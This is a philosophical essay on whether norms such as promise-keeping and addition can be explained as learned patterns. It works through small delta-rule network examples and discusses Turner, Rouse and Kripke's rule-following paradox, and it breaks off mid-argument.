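# Norms and Training: Whether Norms Can Be Explained as Patterns Learned by Connectionist Systems

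## Norms, regularities and trained networks

A norm is a standard by which an action counts as correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. Grammar, arithmetic, etiquette and morality all contain norms, and people learn many of them in childhood through examples and corrections, often before anyone states a rule. Connectionist systems learn in a similar way. They are networks of simple units, natural or artificial, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. Each example slightly changes those strengths. Because of this similarity, some theorists claim that a norm is nothing more than what such training produces in each individual. Others reply that training explains what people do but not why some of it is right and some of it wrong.

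Suppose a child and an artificial network both learn to sort broken promises into wrong and excusable ones. Each gets the cases one at a time, and a teacher corrects the mistakes. By the end, both sort the teacher's cases the same way. Does either follow a norm, or has training only produced a regularity in each one's behavior?

Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017), in *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, tested something close to the child's half of this case. Forty three-year-olds and forty five-year-olds each helped a puppet pull a rope to bring stickers within its reach. Half of the children first heard the puppet promise to share the stickers, and half heard only a request for help. The puppet then announced that it would keep them all. Three-year-olds protested in 40% of trials after a promise and 42% without one. Five-year-olds protested in 47%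 and 33%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The protests did differ in content, which a simple count would not show. Only children who had heard the promise appealed to it ("You promised it to me"), in 17% of trials at age three and 27% at age five, and a few of them used words like "must" and "mustn't". The researchers excluded children who never corrected the puppet's mistakes in a warm-up, so the figures describe children already inclined to correct others.

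Children learn about excuses early too. Leon Li and Michael Tomasello showed 64 children aged three and five videos of puppets that made promises and then let the children down. Duke Today, Duke University's news outlet, reported that the children found some reasons for breaking a promise more defensible than others. In *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise* (2021), five-year-olds judged someone more kindly for breaking a promise in order to help another person than for breaking it to go and play. In earlier work that Kanngiesser and colleagues review, children began to distinguish accidental from deliberate breaches later, at about seven.

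None of this settles whether norms can be explained as learned patterns, because a child could learn the sentence "you promised" from the same examples and corrections that taught the sorting.

### Conforming and following

A regularity is a pattern in what people or things do, and by itself it implies nothing about what they should do. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that everyone may habitually brush their teeth in the evening without a social norm requiring it. A norm can also exist without a matching regularity, since a speed limit still determines what counts as speeding when most drivers exceed it.

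Conforming to a norm means behaving as it requires, for whatever cause, while following it means behaving that way because the norm requires it. In another of Yamada's examples, a sugar cube conforms to the rule "if someone throws you into a glass of water, dissolve", but it follows no rule. A rule can also guide someone who fails to conform to it. A patient who means to take a pill every six hours takes one every five because her watch runs fast. Yamada still counts her as following the rule because it guides what she does.

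Philosophers dispute what the "because" amounts to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's requirement is fairly demanding. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he holds that people who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as giving them a reason to act, and that this separates rule-following from mere habit. Yamada requires less. He counts a woman who habitually drops her change into a jar as following a rule, and he analyses following in terms of dispositions, or what someone would do in given circumstances, including ones that never arise. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, grants that conditioning can make even a simple animal sensitive to a class of things, and adds joint action and teaching to get from there to a rule. There is no case for saying that a bare sorting network follows norms in Hart's sense. Whether it does so in some weaker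 sense is harder to say, and depends on what goes on inside it.

### How a network learns to judge a promise

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation, which it passes along its connections. Each connection has a weight, which is also a number and can be negative. One unit's influence on the next is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up its incoming influences. Some networks then put the sum through a threshold or a smooth curve, while the simplest use the sum itself as the output.

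Learning means changing the weights. In supervised learning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, someone assembles a training set of inputs with the output desired for each, and after every case the procedure moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the desired one. The delta rule, one of the oldest such procedures, sets the size of the move:

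change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

The difference in brackets is the error signal. The learning rate is a constant that makes the steps larger or smaller.

A network for sorting promises can be very small. Let the input x1 be 1 if someone broke a promise and 0 if not. Let x2 be 1 if the other party had released the promiser and 0 if not. The single output is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The teacher supplies two cases. A breach without a release, (1,0), has the target 1, and a breach after a release, (1,1), has the target 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and both weights start at 0.

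On the first case the network outputs 0, so the error is 1. The weight on x1 rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The weight on x2 doesn't change, because x2 is 0. On the second case the weights (0.5, 0) give an output of 0.5, but the target is 0, so the error is −0.5. Both inputs are 1, so both weights fall by 0.25, to (0.25, −0.25). This completes one sweep through the training set. Each further sweep reduces the remaining distance to (1, −1), the weights that get both cases exactly right, by a quarter.

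| Stage | Weights | Breach, no release (1,0) | Breach after release (1,1) | Kept despite release (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first case | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After one sweep | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| After two sweeps | (0.4375, −0.4375) | 0.4375 | 0 | −0.4375 |
| After ten sweeps | (0.944, −0.944) | 0.944 | 0 | −0.944 |
| Limit | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

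In the first row, the blank network conforms to the norm in one case without following it. It correctly outputs 0 for the released breach before it has learned anything.

Training does not always succeed. The textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* (parallel distributed processing) states that the delta rule will bring the error on every training case as close to zero as one likes, provided that some set of weights solves the problem. For some problems, no such set exists. Suppose the teacher also thought it wrong to insist on keeping a promise after a release, since the other party may no longer want the favour. Then (1,0) and (0,1) both need the output 1, which requires both weights to be 1, so the output for (1,1) is 2 instead of 0. This pattern is called exclusive or, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no network with only an input layer and an output layer can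 compute it. Networks with hidden units between those layers can, and the generalised delta rule of 1986 trains them by passing the error signal backwards through the layers. The norms a network can conform to therefore depend on its architecture as well as its training.

### Order, untaught cases and the source of the targets

Reversing the order of the two lessons changes the weights during training. If the released breach comes first, the blank network's output is already correct, so the weights don't change. The unexcused breach then changes them to (0.5, 0). After one sweep, this network outputs 0.5 for both cases, while the network trained in the original order outputs 0.25 for the unexcused breach and 0 for the released one. With more sweeps, the weights of both networks approach (1, −1).

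*Commutator Memory* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. After one small training step on each of two data sources, the weights from the order 1-then-2 differ from those of the order 2-then-1 by approximately

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

where η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the error on a source, and H records how that slope changes as the weights move. In plainer terms, the first lesson alters the error that the second lesson will find. For the promise network, with half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, the formula gives exactly (−0.25, −0.25), which is the gap between (0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0). In four language models this quantity identified which of two trained models came from which order in 92% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

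As in the small network, the trace grew weaker with further training. Other traces seem to last longer. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that language models' internal activations encode when in training they learned something, and that this signal survived prolonged training on shuffled data. The order of examples is also only one of the ways that past training influences a large network. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds the running summaries of past adjustments that many training procedures keep and the route that the weights have taken, and notes that there is no agreed test for telling these influences apart. Two learners can therefore reach the same verdicts even though their weights retain traces of different training histories.

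The last column of the table concerns a case, (0,1), that the teacher never presented, in which the promiser kept the promise although the other party had released her. The network's output for this case tends to −1. Connectionists call this extension of learning to new cases generalisation. According to *Learning in PDP Models*, a lesson changes the response to another input in proportion to the error on that lesson and to the overlap between the two inputs. The unexcused breach (1,0) shares no active input with (0,1), so lessons on it have no direct effect on the response to (0,1). The −1 comes entirely from lessons on the released breach, each of which lowered the weight on "release".

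The output −1 has no meaning on the teacher's scale. Neither lesson was about praise, though one could read the number as praise for doing more than she had to. It is negative because a network this simple can classify a released breach as not wrong only by subtracting something whenever a release is present. If the output unit has a threshold, so that it outputs 1 for any sum above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the same final weights produce the verdict "not wrong". The same lessons can therefore lead to different verdicts on the new case depending on the choice of output unit. This is a small instance of the underdetermination that Saul Kripke illustrated with his invented function "quus".

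The delta rule also needs targets, because it calculates error by subtracting the actual output from the desired one. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960), an early source of the rule, describes a machine whose operator supplied the targets. He set up a crude letter on a four-by-four array of toggle switches and used another switch to enter the output he wanted. He then adjusted 17 weights, each adjustment removing one seventeenth of the error, until the meter showed the desired reading. Widrow and Hoff called this routine "purely mechanical", which is true of the adjustments but not of the decision that a T should read +60 and an F −60. They described the system as organising itself to comply with the wishes of its designer.

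The promise network depends on its teacher in the same way. If the teacher swaps the two targets, so that the unexcused breach gets 0 and the released one gets 1, the same procedure just as readily produces the weights (0, 1) and the opposite verdicts. The example therefore shows a learner acquiring a standard that its teacher already uses. It cannot show training producing a standard where there was none before, and it leaves open whether the teacher's own standard is only the product of earlier training. Some forms of learning use no targets. Hebb's rule, in its unsupervised form, strengthens the connections between units that are active together. Without targets, however, it has no error signal, and no output counts as a mistake by the rule itself.

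### Cause, correctness and authority

Much of the argument about norms and training depends on distinguishing what causes behaviour from what makes it correct or incorrect, and both from whether anyone ought to comply with the norm.

The starting weights, the two cases, their order and the learning rate together give a complete causal explanation of why the promise network's output is 0.25 after one sweep. Nobody can give such an explanation for a child, though that may be only because a child is more complex.

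Correctness is harder to explain as a pattern learned in training. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 of them in about 200 rounds. Partway through, it produced forms like "broked", as children do, and further training removed them. The same procedure produced the weights behind "broked" and the weights behind the later "broke", and a full record of the adjustments would not show which form was the mistake. "Broked" is a mistake because English speakers say "broke". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) makes a parallel point about dispositions, which appear to be facts about what people would do, not what they ought to do.

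Yamada thinks this objection confuses a rule with the state of following it. Facts about a person's dispositions may make it true that she is following the rule "if C, do A". They do not make it true that the rule demands A when C, but they do not need to. Similarly, the facts that make her believe the number of stars is odd do not need to make the number odd. This seems right, and it removes one reason to think that no causal account of rule-following could work. But it assumes that there is a fact about which rule she is following.

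Whether a rule has authority is a separate question from whether it sets a standard of correctness. Yamada gives the example of an SS officer who follows a rule to kill any Jews he sees. Sparing someone would break the rule, but the officer has no justification for following it. Similarly, suppose a teacher trained a network with the targets for broken promises reversed. The network would be correct by his standard, and the cause of every weight would be known, but this would not give anyone a reason to break a promise.

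## Norms as individual training histories

The promise network learned its standard from a teacher. If she learned hers from earlier lessons, and her own teachers learned theirs the same way, a norm may be nothing more than a large number of separate training histories. Stephen Turner, a philosopher and social theorist at the University of South Florida, has defended a similar view since the 1990s. He argues that people can cooperate without having learned the same thing, and that their belief in a binding rule explains what they do, whether or not the rule binds them.

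### The tacit rule book

Many social theorists hold that people can talk, trade or conduct a trial together because they share unspoken knowledge, which the theorists call practices. Turner argues against the idea that this knowledge is shared in *Brains/Practices/Relativism*, whose opening essay, "Throwing Out the Tacit Rule Book", first appeared in 2001. He takes practices to be whatever people must learn, apart from language, before they can take part in an activity. Written rules don't remove the need for such learning, because people must still learn how to apply them, as a judge must learn how to interpret a statute. Some practices have an elaborate vocabulary, such as house painters' terms for mistakes, but small children who flirt have presumably learned something they have no words for.

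The usual argument for sharing is that people understand one another and could not do so unless they shared something. Turner objects that this argument works only if nothing else could explain their understanding, and he points to a similar argument in cognitive science. People can calculate and speak grammatically, and logicians and linguists can write down rules that give the same results. It seemed to follow that the mind contains such rules and applies them. Connectionist networks offered another explanation. One of Turner's examples is a network that learns to detect cancers in images through feedback on its predictions, without being given a rule.

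Turner's own argument starts from the fact that learning always changes a state that earlier learning has already shaped. Two learners with different pasts therefore change differently, even in the same lesson, and may end up in different states. These states may still enable them to do the same things. So two people who can both perform a task need not have the same thing inside them, and they can cooperate without it. Turner expects these differences to grow as the chain of learning events gets longer.

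A slightly larger promise network shows how this can happen. It has a third input, x3, which is 1 if the disappointed party complains and 0 if not. The teacher gives the same two lessons as before, but happens to pick only cases with complaints. An unexcused breach is then (1,0,1), with the target 1, and a released breach is (1,1,1), with the target 0. Suppose network A has already learned to respond to breaches and network B to complaints. Both then train on the two lessons with the delta rule until the error is nearly zero.

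| Network | Starting weights | Final weights | Breach, complaint | Released breach, complaint | Breach, no complaint (never taught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two inputs x1 and x3 have the same value in both lessons, so every correction changes their weights by the same amount. More training on these lessons will never remove the difference between A and B, although the teacher judges them equally good.

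As the last column shows, A and B have "the same competence" only if the only cases that matter involve complaints. Turner accepts something similar for human skills when he says that mastery depends on the learner's purposes and on the material to which she applies what she has learned.

### Common end points

Turner relies heavily on a 1993 paper by Paul Smolensky, Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata, which sets out what they call the central paradox of cognition. Theories of grammar and logic suggest that the mind manipulates symbols by rules, but the brain seems to manipulate a large set of numbers, the activity levels of its neurons. Human behaviour is also too sensitive to the statistics of experience for rules to describe it fully. The researchers showed that a pattern of activity spread over many units can function nearly like a symbolic structure. This happens when the spread of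 activation maximises a quantity they call Harmony. Roughly, Harmony is high when units joined by positive weights are active together and units joined by negative weights are not.

This result helps Turner, because it shows how behaviour can look rule-governed without explicit rules in the head. But if everyone who learns a grammar is moving towards maximal Harmony, they may arrive at much the same equivalents of rules from different starting points. Turner concedes this. He thinks it likely where information is plentiful and suitably structured, but leaves open how often that is. He adds that the paper does not address whether several different arrangements could be equally harmonious. He sees no reason why they could not be, and notes that actual speakers of a language do vary.

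The small networks support both of his points. In the original promise network, with two inputs, the two lessons determine both weights, so training leads to (1, −1) from any starting point. With the third input, the same two lessons allow a range of solutions, and a network's history determines which one it reaches. One more lesson, about a breach that nobody complains about, would bring A and B to the same weights. Whether different histories leave lasting differences is therefore an empirical question whose answer depends on the lessons and the architecture.

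Turner may have conceded more than the paper requires. As he reports it, Harmony concerns how activation spreads through a network with given weights as it settles on an output, not which weights learning produces. Two speakers' networks could therefore have different weights even if each maximised Harmony given its own.

### Learning that two and two make four

Children learn to add in different ways. Some count on their fingers, some sing the numbers, and others learn a great deal by rote and only connect it later. Their motives also differ. In Turner's description, one child wants to avoid humiliation at the blackboard and another enjoys getting things right. Yet nearly all of them learn to add 2 and 2, and none of these differences affects that competence.

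Turner calls one explanation the snap-on model. In this model, the child guesses and accepts correction for a while without understanding. Then she suddenly grasps the rule, the same one everyone else has. From then on, her earlier lessons have no effect. Turner says this fits a certain reading of Wittgenstein, though he doubts that reading is the best one.

The click is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Suppose the teacher of the original promise network can't see its numerical output, only a verdict at the end of each sweep, which is "wrong" if the output is above 0.5 and "not wrong" otherwise. For the unexcused breach, the outputs after the first three sweeps are 0.25, 0.4375 and about 0.58. She sees the mistaken verdict "not wrong" twice, then the correct one from the third sweep on. The third sweep changed the weights in the same gradual way as all the others, even though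 the network seems to have suddenly learned the rule.

This doesn't refute the snap-on model for children, who may have real moments of insight. A sudden improvement is also compatible with Turner's view. The model's distinctive claim is that how a learner reached the rule stops mattering once they have it. Turner doubts this because he thinks mastery is usually not the same thing for different people, though he admits that he has no knockdown argument. His reason is more convincing for flirting or judging than for adding 2 and 2, where everyone is supposed to reach the same answer. But even in arithmetic, a child who has memorised a table and a child who counts may agree on 2 + 2 and differ on a sum that neither has met.

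### Belief in a binding law

Unlike the work discussed so far, Turner's *Explaining the Normative* (2010) denies that there are norms, or comes close to denying it. It argues against what Turner calls normativism, the view that norms are real facts which causal explanation leaves out. He counts as normativists those who think that a special kind of fact makes words meaningful, inferences valid and laws binding.

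Turner's main example is the law. In *The Argument of Explaining the Normative*, a short summary of his book, he argues that to explain what judges and policemen do, we need only the fact that they believe the law is binding. A normativist says that the law really is binding, and that people's beliefs are not enough to explain this. Turner replies that the extra fact seems necessary only because the normativist has already described the situation in normative terms. It is not needed if the same events are described as beliefs and actions.

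Turner compares this extra fact with *hau*. According to the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, the Maori believed that a force called *hau* attached to a gift and that the recipient had to expiate it by giving something in return. Turner says even a committed normativist would agree that *hau* doesn't exist and that belief in it kept the exchange of gifts going. He asks why we should treat the bindingness of our own laws differently. He calls such ideas Good Bad Theories because they are good for coordinating people and assigning blame but bad as explanations. He thinks much of normativism consists in mistaking our own society's Good Bad Theories for descriptions of reality.

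The comparison is a strong objection to the view that feeling bound proves that something binds us. It is less clear that it shows norms don't exist. As Turner describes it, the Maori theory claims that a force attaches to the gift and that the recipient owes a return. An anthropologist can reject the first claim and still report that someone who kept a gift and gave nothing back had broken a Maori norm. Turner could accept that report if it means only that other Maori would have believed he did wrong and treated him accordingly. The dispute is then about whether this reading leaves out part of what the report means.

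Jesús Zamora-Bonilla, a Spanish philosopher of science who shares much of Turner's hostility to normativism, thinks it does. In *Normativity Without Normativism*, he imagines that he owes €25,000 in income tax but, because of a slip in his return, believes he owes €25,009. The tax office's computer ignores differences of less than €10, so nobody there has any belief about what he owes. He still owes €25,000, although no one believes it. He says that beliefs and decisions, including those of the people who made the tax law, must somehow create the obligation, but that it does not consist in anyone's belief in that particular obligation.

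Turner could answer that nobody in this story acts on the figure of €25,000, so it has no conduct to explain, and explaining conduct was all he required of belief. But this would show only that the obligation plays no causal role in this case, not that it is unreal in the way that *hau* is. Zamora-Bonilla compares obligations with chromosomes and rainbows, which scientists explained without denying that they exist. He expects the same for obligations, and accuses Turner of coming close to explaining them away.

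A more natural reply would be that the figure follows from the tax law, which people do believe in, and some arithmetic. This seems true, but €25,000 follows, rather than €25,009, only if the taxpayer really did make a mistake. Turner would then need to explain what it is to apply a rule correctly, and belief in the rule does not explain this.

### Mutual accountability

Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science at Wesleyan University, accepts Turner's criticism of shared mental contents but denies that it applies to norms. He first replied to Turner in 2001, in the same collection as the essay on the tacit rule book. *Practice Theory* (Rouse 2007) sets out his position at greater length. Turner had attacked two ideas of what unites a practice, shared assumptions and regularities in what participants do. Rouse agrees that both ideas fail but thinks Turner overlooked a third.

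For Rouse, an action is part of a practice when it is appropriate for others to hold the person who did it to account, by asking whether she carried on the practice correctly. People can also hold someone to account correctly or incorrectly, so others may hold the critic to account in turn. (Rouse draws here on Robert Brandom's view that people institute norms through assessment.) His simplest example is a parent who tells a child, "We don't hit other children, do we?" The parent says this to hold the child to a norm, though it is false as a description, since the child has just hit someone.

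The participants in such a practice need not share the same habits. The judge, the lawyers and the defendant in a trial do different things and learned them in different ways. They take part in one trial because each can challenge what the others do. They need not agree on the norms either. Rouse cites Alasdair MacIntyre's remark that the tradition of Judaism consists partly of a continuous argument about what it means to be a Jew. In Rouse's view, what counts as correct is often at stake in a practice, and the participants are still working it out.

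This account fits the training histories well. Despite their different weights, networks A and B could correct each other about a breach that nobody complains about. But Rouse's definition contains the word "appropriate", so it explains one normative notion with another. He accepts this, and holds that normativity is irreducible but can still be explained, and that the causes surrounding an action affect its normative significance but do not determine it.

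Turner considers this the decisive weakness. In *Explaining Normativity* (2007), he calls the result of Rouse's strategy uninformative and asks whether there is anything left for it to explain. He compares the dispute with older ones about Hans Kelsen, the legal theorist who tried to account for the validity of law without reducing it to social facts. Turner says those disputes were also about whether normativity adds anything to ordinary explanation.

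Turner's answer is right about explanations of behaviour. A woman's upbringing, her beliefs and her neighbour's behaviour may explain why she rebukes him. Adding that the rebuke was appropriate does not improve the explanation, although her belief that it was appropriate may well be part of it. But Rouse also wants to say what makes many different actions parts of one practice. Suppose a chess player has learned to move a knight and has also come to tap her foot while thinking. A causal record of how she acquired both habits would not show that only the first is part of chess. Nor would a better causal account of the player explain why a knight move was illegal.

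In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner 2025), Turner has since described a practice as something that people discover by comparison when their expectations fail. His example is a Chinese department chair who fell silent during their conversations. Turner took the silence for incomprehension and repeated his point more forcefully, which produced more silence. He later learned from a travel guide that this was how the Chinese reacted when they disliked what someone was saying. On this view, there is no prior fact about where one practice stops and another begins, because that depends on who is comparing and what surprised them. This is a real alternative to Rouse's account for customs that strike an outsider as odd. It works less well for chess, because players can tell an illegal move from a nervous habit without comparing themselves with an outsider.

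### Where Turner and Rouse stand now

*Normativity and Naturalism in the Social Sciences* (2015), a collection on the philosophy of social science, traces many of its questions to the long-running debate between Turner and Rouse.

Turner stands by his definition of practices, though he would now give more weight to public things. He had already moved that way in *Understanding the Tacit* (2013), which treats habits as the silent part of a larger whole. The other parts, such as rituals and performances, are public, and each person adjusts to them. In the interview with Elizabeth Shove and Manuel Baeriswyl, he says that people do not have "cookie cutter brains that have downloaded the same programme", and that each person develops their own way of dealing with the same public objects. On this view, the things people share are outside their heads. He gives the example of standard screw threads,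 which let people who never meet fit parts together because earlier people built their knowledge into the objects.

Turner has also become more willing to talk about norms. According to its abstract, Turner (2021), in *Normativity, Practices, and the Substrate*, outlines a view of norms based on the legal theorist Georg Jellinek's "normative power of the real" and links it to Russian developmental psychology. Jellinek thought that people tend to treat what is regularly done as what ought to be done. This is a causal account of how a regularity comes to feel like a norm, so it agrees with Turner's earlier position. It would explain why a child who has always seen people keep their promises objects when someone breaks one, but it would not settle whether the child is right to object.

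Rouse maintains his position on normativity in *An Interview with Joseph Rouse* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Rouse, 2025). He still says that Turner was "spot on" about the two conceptions he attacked, but wrong to think that there were no others. He describes normativity as people treating one another as open to assessment by norms that are themselves at issue. He adds that a person must sometimes break a rule to live up to the reason it matters. Breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help an injured stranger could be such a case.

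Despite their long quarrel, Turner and Rouse both deny that people who share a practice have the same thing in their heads, and both look instead to what happens between people in public. Turner nevertheless puts Rouse among the theorists who treat a practice as a single identifiable thing, usually with a goal. This seems unfair, because Rouse thinks that participants may disagree about what their practice is. Turner objects more generally to theories that turn practices into objects. In the interview he calls this "a premature stopping point" because it avoids the work of explanation. He says that his own approach was always about explanation and not about what exists, and he wants to know what goes on in each person. Rouse can welcome that research, and denies only that its results would settle which performances are correct.

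### Does Turner use norms himself?

Turner calls normativist arguments circular and Rouse's account uninformative. Since these criticisms depend on standards, his opponents reply that he relies on norms of reasoning while denying that such norms exist. Turner discusses this reply, known as *tu quoque* ("you too"), and admits that it seems compelling. Nobody has to believe in *hau*, but it is hard to see how anyone could argue without relying on rationality.

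Turner first answers that he uses words such as "correct" non-normatively, so they do not commit him to normative facts. He also argues that rationality and concepts are abstractions that must somehow be connected to actual human beings. Any full account of reasoning must therefore include how people learn, form habits and become disposed to reason in certain ways. Turner asks what a normative part would add to an account that already includes these.

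The remaining difficulty is explaining how people understand one another. A normativist can say that we understand others only by treating them as rational. Turner proposes that we understand them through empathy instead. People can follow another person's reasoning even when it contradicts itself, so understanding does not require the other person to satisfy some principle of rationality. He finds support in mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. He suggests that this kind of understanding could account for everything that normative abstractions were supposed to explain, but going from recognising a reach for a cup to recognising an invalid proof is a very large step.

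Zamora-Bonilla points out that discovering someone's mistake takes more than following her reasoning through empathy. He also compares the reasoning she carried out with the reasoning she should have carried out. He thinks this "should" can have a naturalistic explanation too. He proposes that it refers to what she would do if she honoured her commitments as the person assessing her interprets them. This makes it possible to answer the normativists without giving up the difference between good and bad reasoning.

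This seems a better response than Turner's. A person can use a standard before anyone has explained what standards are, so the *tu quoque* argument does not show that there is a separate realm of normative facts. But it does show that Turner cannot treat the standards of argument exactly as he treats *hau*. He can explain gift exchange while believing that *hau* is a fiction. If he thought the fault in circular reasoning was also a fiction, his charge of circularity would only be a report of how he and similarly trained readers react to certain arguments. He could accept this, but a normativist with different training would then have no reason to be troubled by the charge.

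### What follows if histories differ

The claim that people with the same competence may differ internally is plausible, and the networks show that it is at least possible. It counts against any theory on which following a norm means having a particular mental content that all its followers share. It also undermines the inference from successful communication to a shared set of rules, an inference that much social theory relied on.

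Differences in people's training histories don't count against norms as standards. Two calculators with different circuits can both be wrong about 2 + 2, and drivers who learned in different countries can all exceed the same speed limit. Turner's own example depends on a standard of this kind. He says of arithmetic lessons that "there are right answers", and he needs some such claim to explain how the children's different routes lead to the same competence. He could add that a right answer is simply one that teachers accept, and that they accept it because of their own training. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from differences in training histories. It needs the further claim that norms consist only of people's beliefs and reactions, and the tax case is a serious difficulty for that claim.

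There is also a tension between Turner's two arguments. He explains what judges do by their belief that the law is binding, but if no two judges have the same thing in their heads, he needs to explain how they can all hold the same belief. He could reasonably say that their different inner states have the same effects, or that they all respond to the same public texts and ceremonies. But if different inner states can amount to the same belief, they can also amount to a grasp of the same rule. Different histories therefore give no more reason to doubt that people share rules than to doubt that they share the beliefs his own explanation depends on.

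The hardest cases for Turner are those in which different histories lead to different answers. Networks A and B give the same answers on everything their teacher taught them, but different answers about a breach that nobody complains about. Their training histories fully explain both answers. If one of the networks is wrong, something other than the lessons must settle which rule they were meant to teach, because the lessons fit both rules.

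## Which rule a finite training history teaches

According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, everyone who has learned to add is in the same position as those two networks. His *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops an argument that struck him in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. In it, a sceptic asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "+". If nothing does, arithmetic lessons don't teach one rule rather than another, and there is little reason to think that lessons about promises do.

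### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic replies that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. He suggests that until now she has meant quaddition by it, a function that Kripke also calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke grants that this suggestion is "absolutely wild". But if it is false, something about the woman must make it false, and the sceptic argues that nothing does:

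1. If she meant addition, some fact about her made this so.
2. That fact must determine the correct answer to every sum, including those she has never met, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125.
3. All her past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition.
4. Any instructions she gave herself consist of more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too. If she says that adding two heaps means counting them together, he can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more items.
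5. No other fact about her does better, whether it is a disposition, an image in her mind, a special experience of meaning addition, or the greater simplicity of addition.

If this is right, she never meant addition. The same reasoning will apply tomorrow to what she means today, and it applies to "green" and "promise" as well as "+". So it seems that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and his own solution relies on agreement within a community.

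The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and he grants the woman a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. He questions only whether "+", as she used it, stood for the function that gives 125, not how she can be sure of her answer.

Some philosophers answer that the fact that a person means addition is basic and can't be explained in other terms. Paul Boghossian is sympathetic to this view about the contents of thoughts. The view doesn't help anyone who hopes to explain norms as learned patterns, because it implies that no description of a person's training could explain her grasp of a rule.

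A small network can be given lessons that fit more than one rule. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and a third input, x3, which is 1 if either number is 57 or more and 0 otherwise. A teacher trains it by the delta rule, in small steps, on addition problems in which both numbers are below 57. The weights on x1 and x2 both approach 1. The weight on x3 never changes, because x3 is 0 in every lesson. Suppose this weight started at 0 in network C and at −120 in network D.

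| Network | Final weights | 12 + 10 | 56 + 56 | 68 + 57 (never taught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 22 | 112 | 125 |
| D | (1, 1, −120) | 22 | 112 | 5 |

D computes one of the infinitely many functions that fit the same lessons, though not exactly quaddition, since it gives 10 for 70 + 60. The sceptic seems to have overstated the case, because the weight on x3 distinguishes C from D even though their past answers don't. C would give 125 for 68 + 57 and D would give 5, even if neither were ever tested on that sum.

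Dispositionalists think a similar fact settles what people mean. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, quotes Kripke's statement of their view that the function someone means by "+" is the one whose values she is disposed to give when asked. Kripke makes three objections to this view.

### Numbers too large to add

Nobody is disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers, because some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too long for the woman to add. Her dispositions then fit both functions.

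The formula defined by network C's weights appears to escape this objection because it gives x1 + x2 for all numbers, however large, but any computer that runs the network is finite. The 32-bit floating-point format, a common way of storing numbers, cannot represent 16,777,217, so on a computer that uses it, C outputs 16,777,216 for 16,777,216 + 1. The weights determine an output for every input the machine can represent, and for no others.

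Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense. A fragile glass could break in any of infinitely many places. It would break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Similarly, the woman's answer to an enormous sum could be the one she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough.

Boghossian points out that the glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same kind of glass, but a woman who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes that she is capable of becoming world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Blackburn can't appeal to her "procedures", because using a procedure is already following a rule.

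Blackburn's reply works rather better for networks than for people. An engineer can copy C's weights to a computer with a 64-bit format, where C answers 16,777,217, and this changes C much less than a new brain would change a person. But the larger format also has a limit, and there are many ways to go on past any limit. Anyone who says that C "really" computes what it would compute with unlimited precision is choosing exact addition as the way to go on.

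Many norms don't face this problem. The original promise network can only ever meet four cases, and its weights settle all of them.

### Dispositions to err

Suppose a man called Smith never carries when he adds, so he gets 28 for 19 plus 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a different function, addition without carrying, and his answer is correct.

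This objection is harder to answer for networks than for people. D's weights and computer work perfectly when it answers 5 to 68 + 57, and 5 is the correct output if the standard is the function they define. By that standard, a network makes a mistake only if something damages it. If D's answer is a mistake, it must be one by some other standard.

The error signal can't supply that standard, because by the end of training the error was zero for all of D's lessons. The teacher is a better candidate, since she meant to teach addition and would mark the 5 wrong. But she has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic will ask what made it true that she meant to teach addition. Other answers base the standard on correction by a whole community, or on what a mechanism was selected to do.

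### What people will do and what they should do

Kripke's third and best-known objection is that the "relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." If the woman meant addition and wants to keep to what she meant, she should answer 125, but she may not, since she could be tired or careless.

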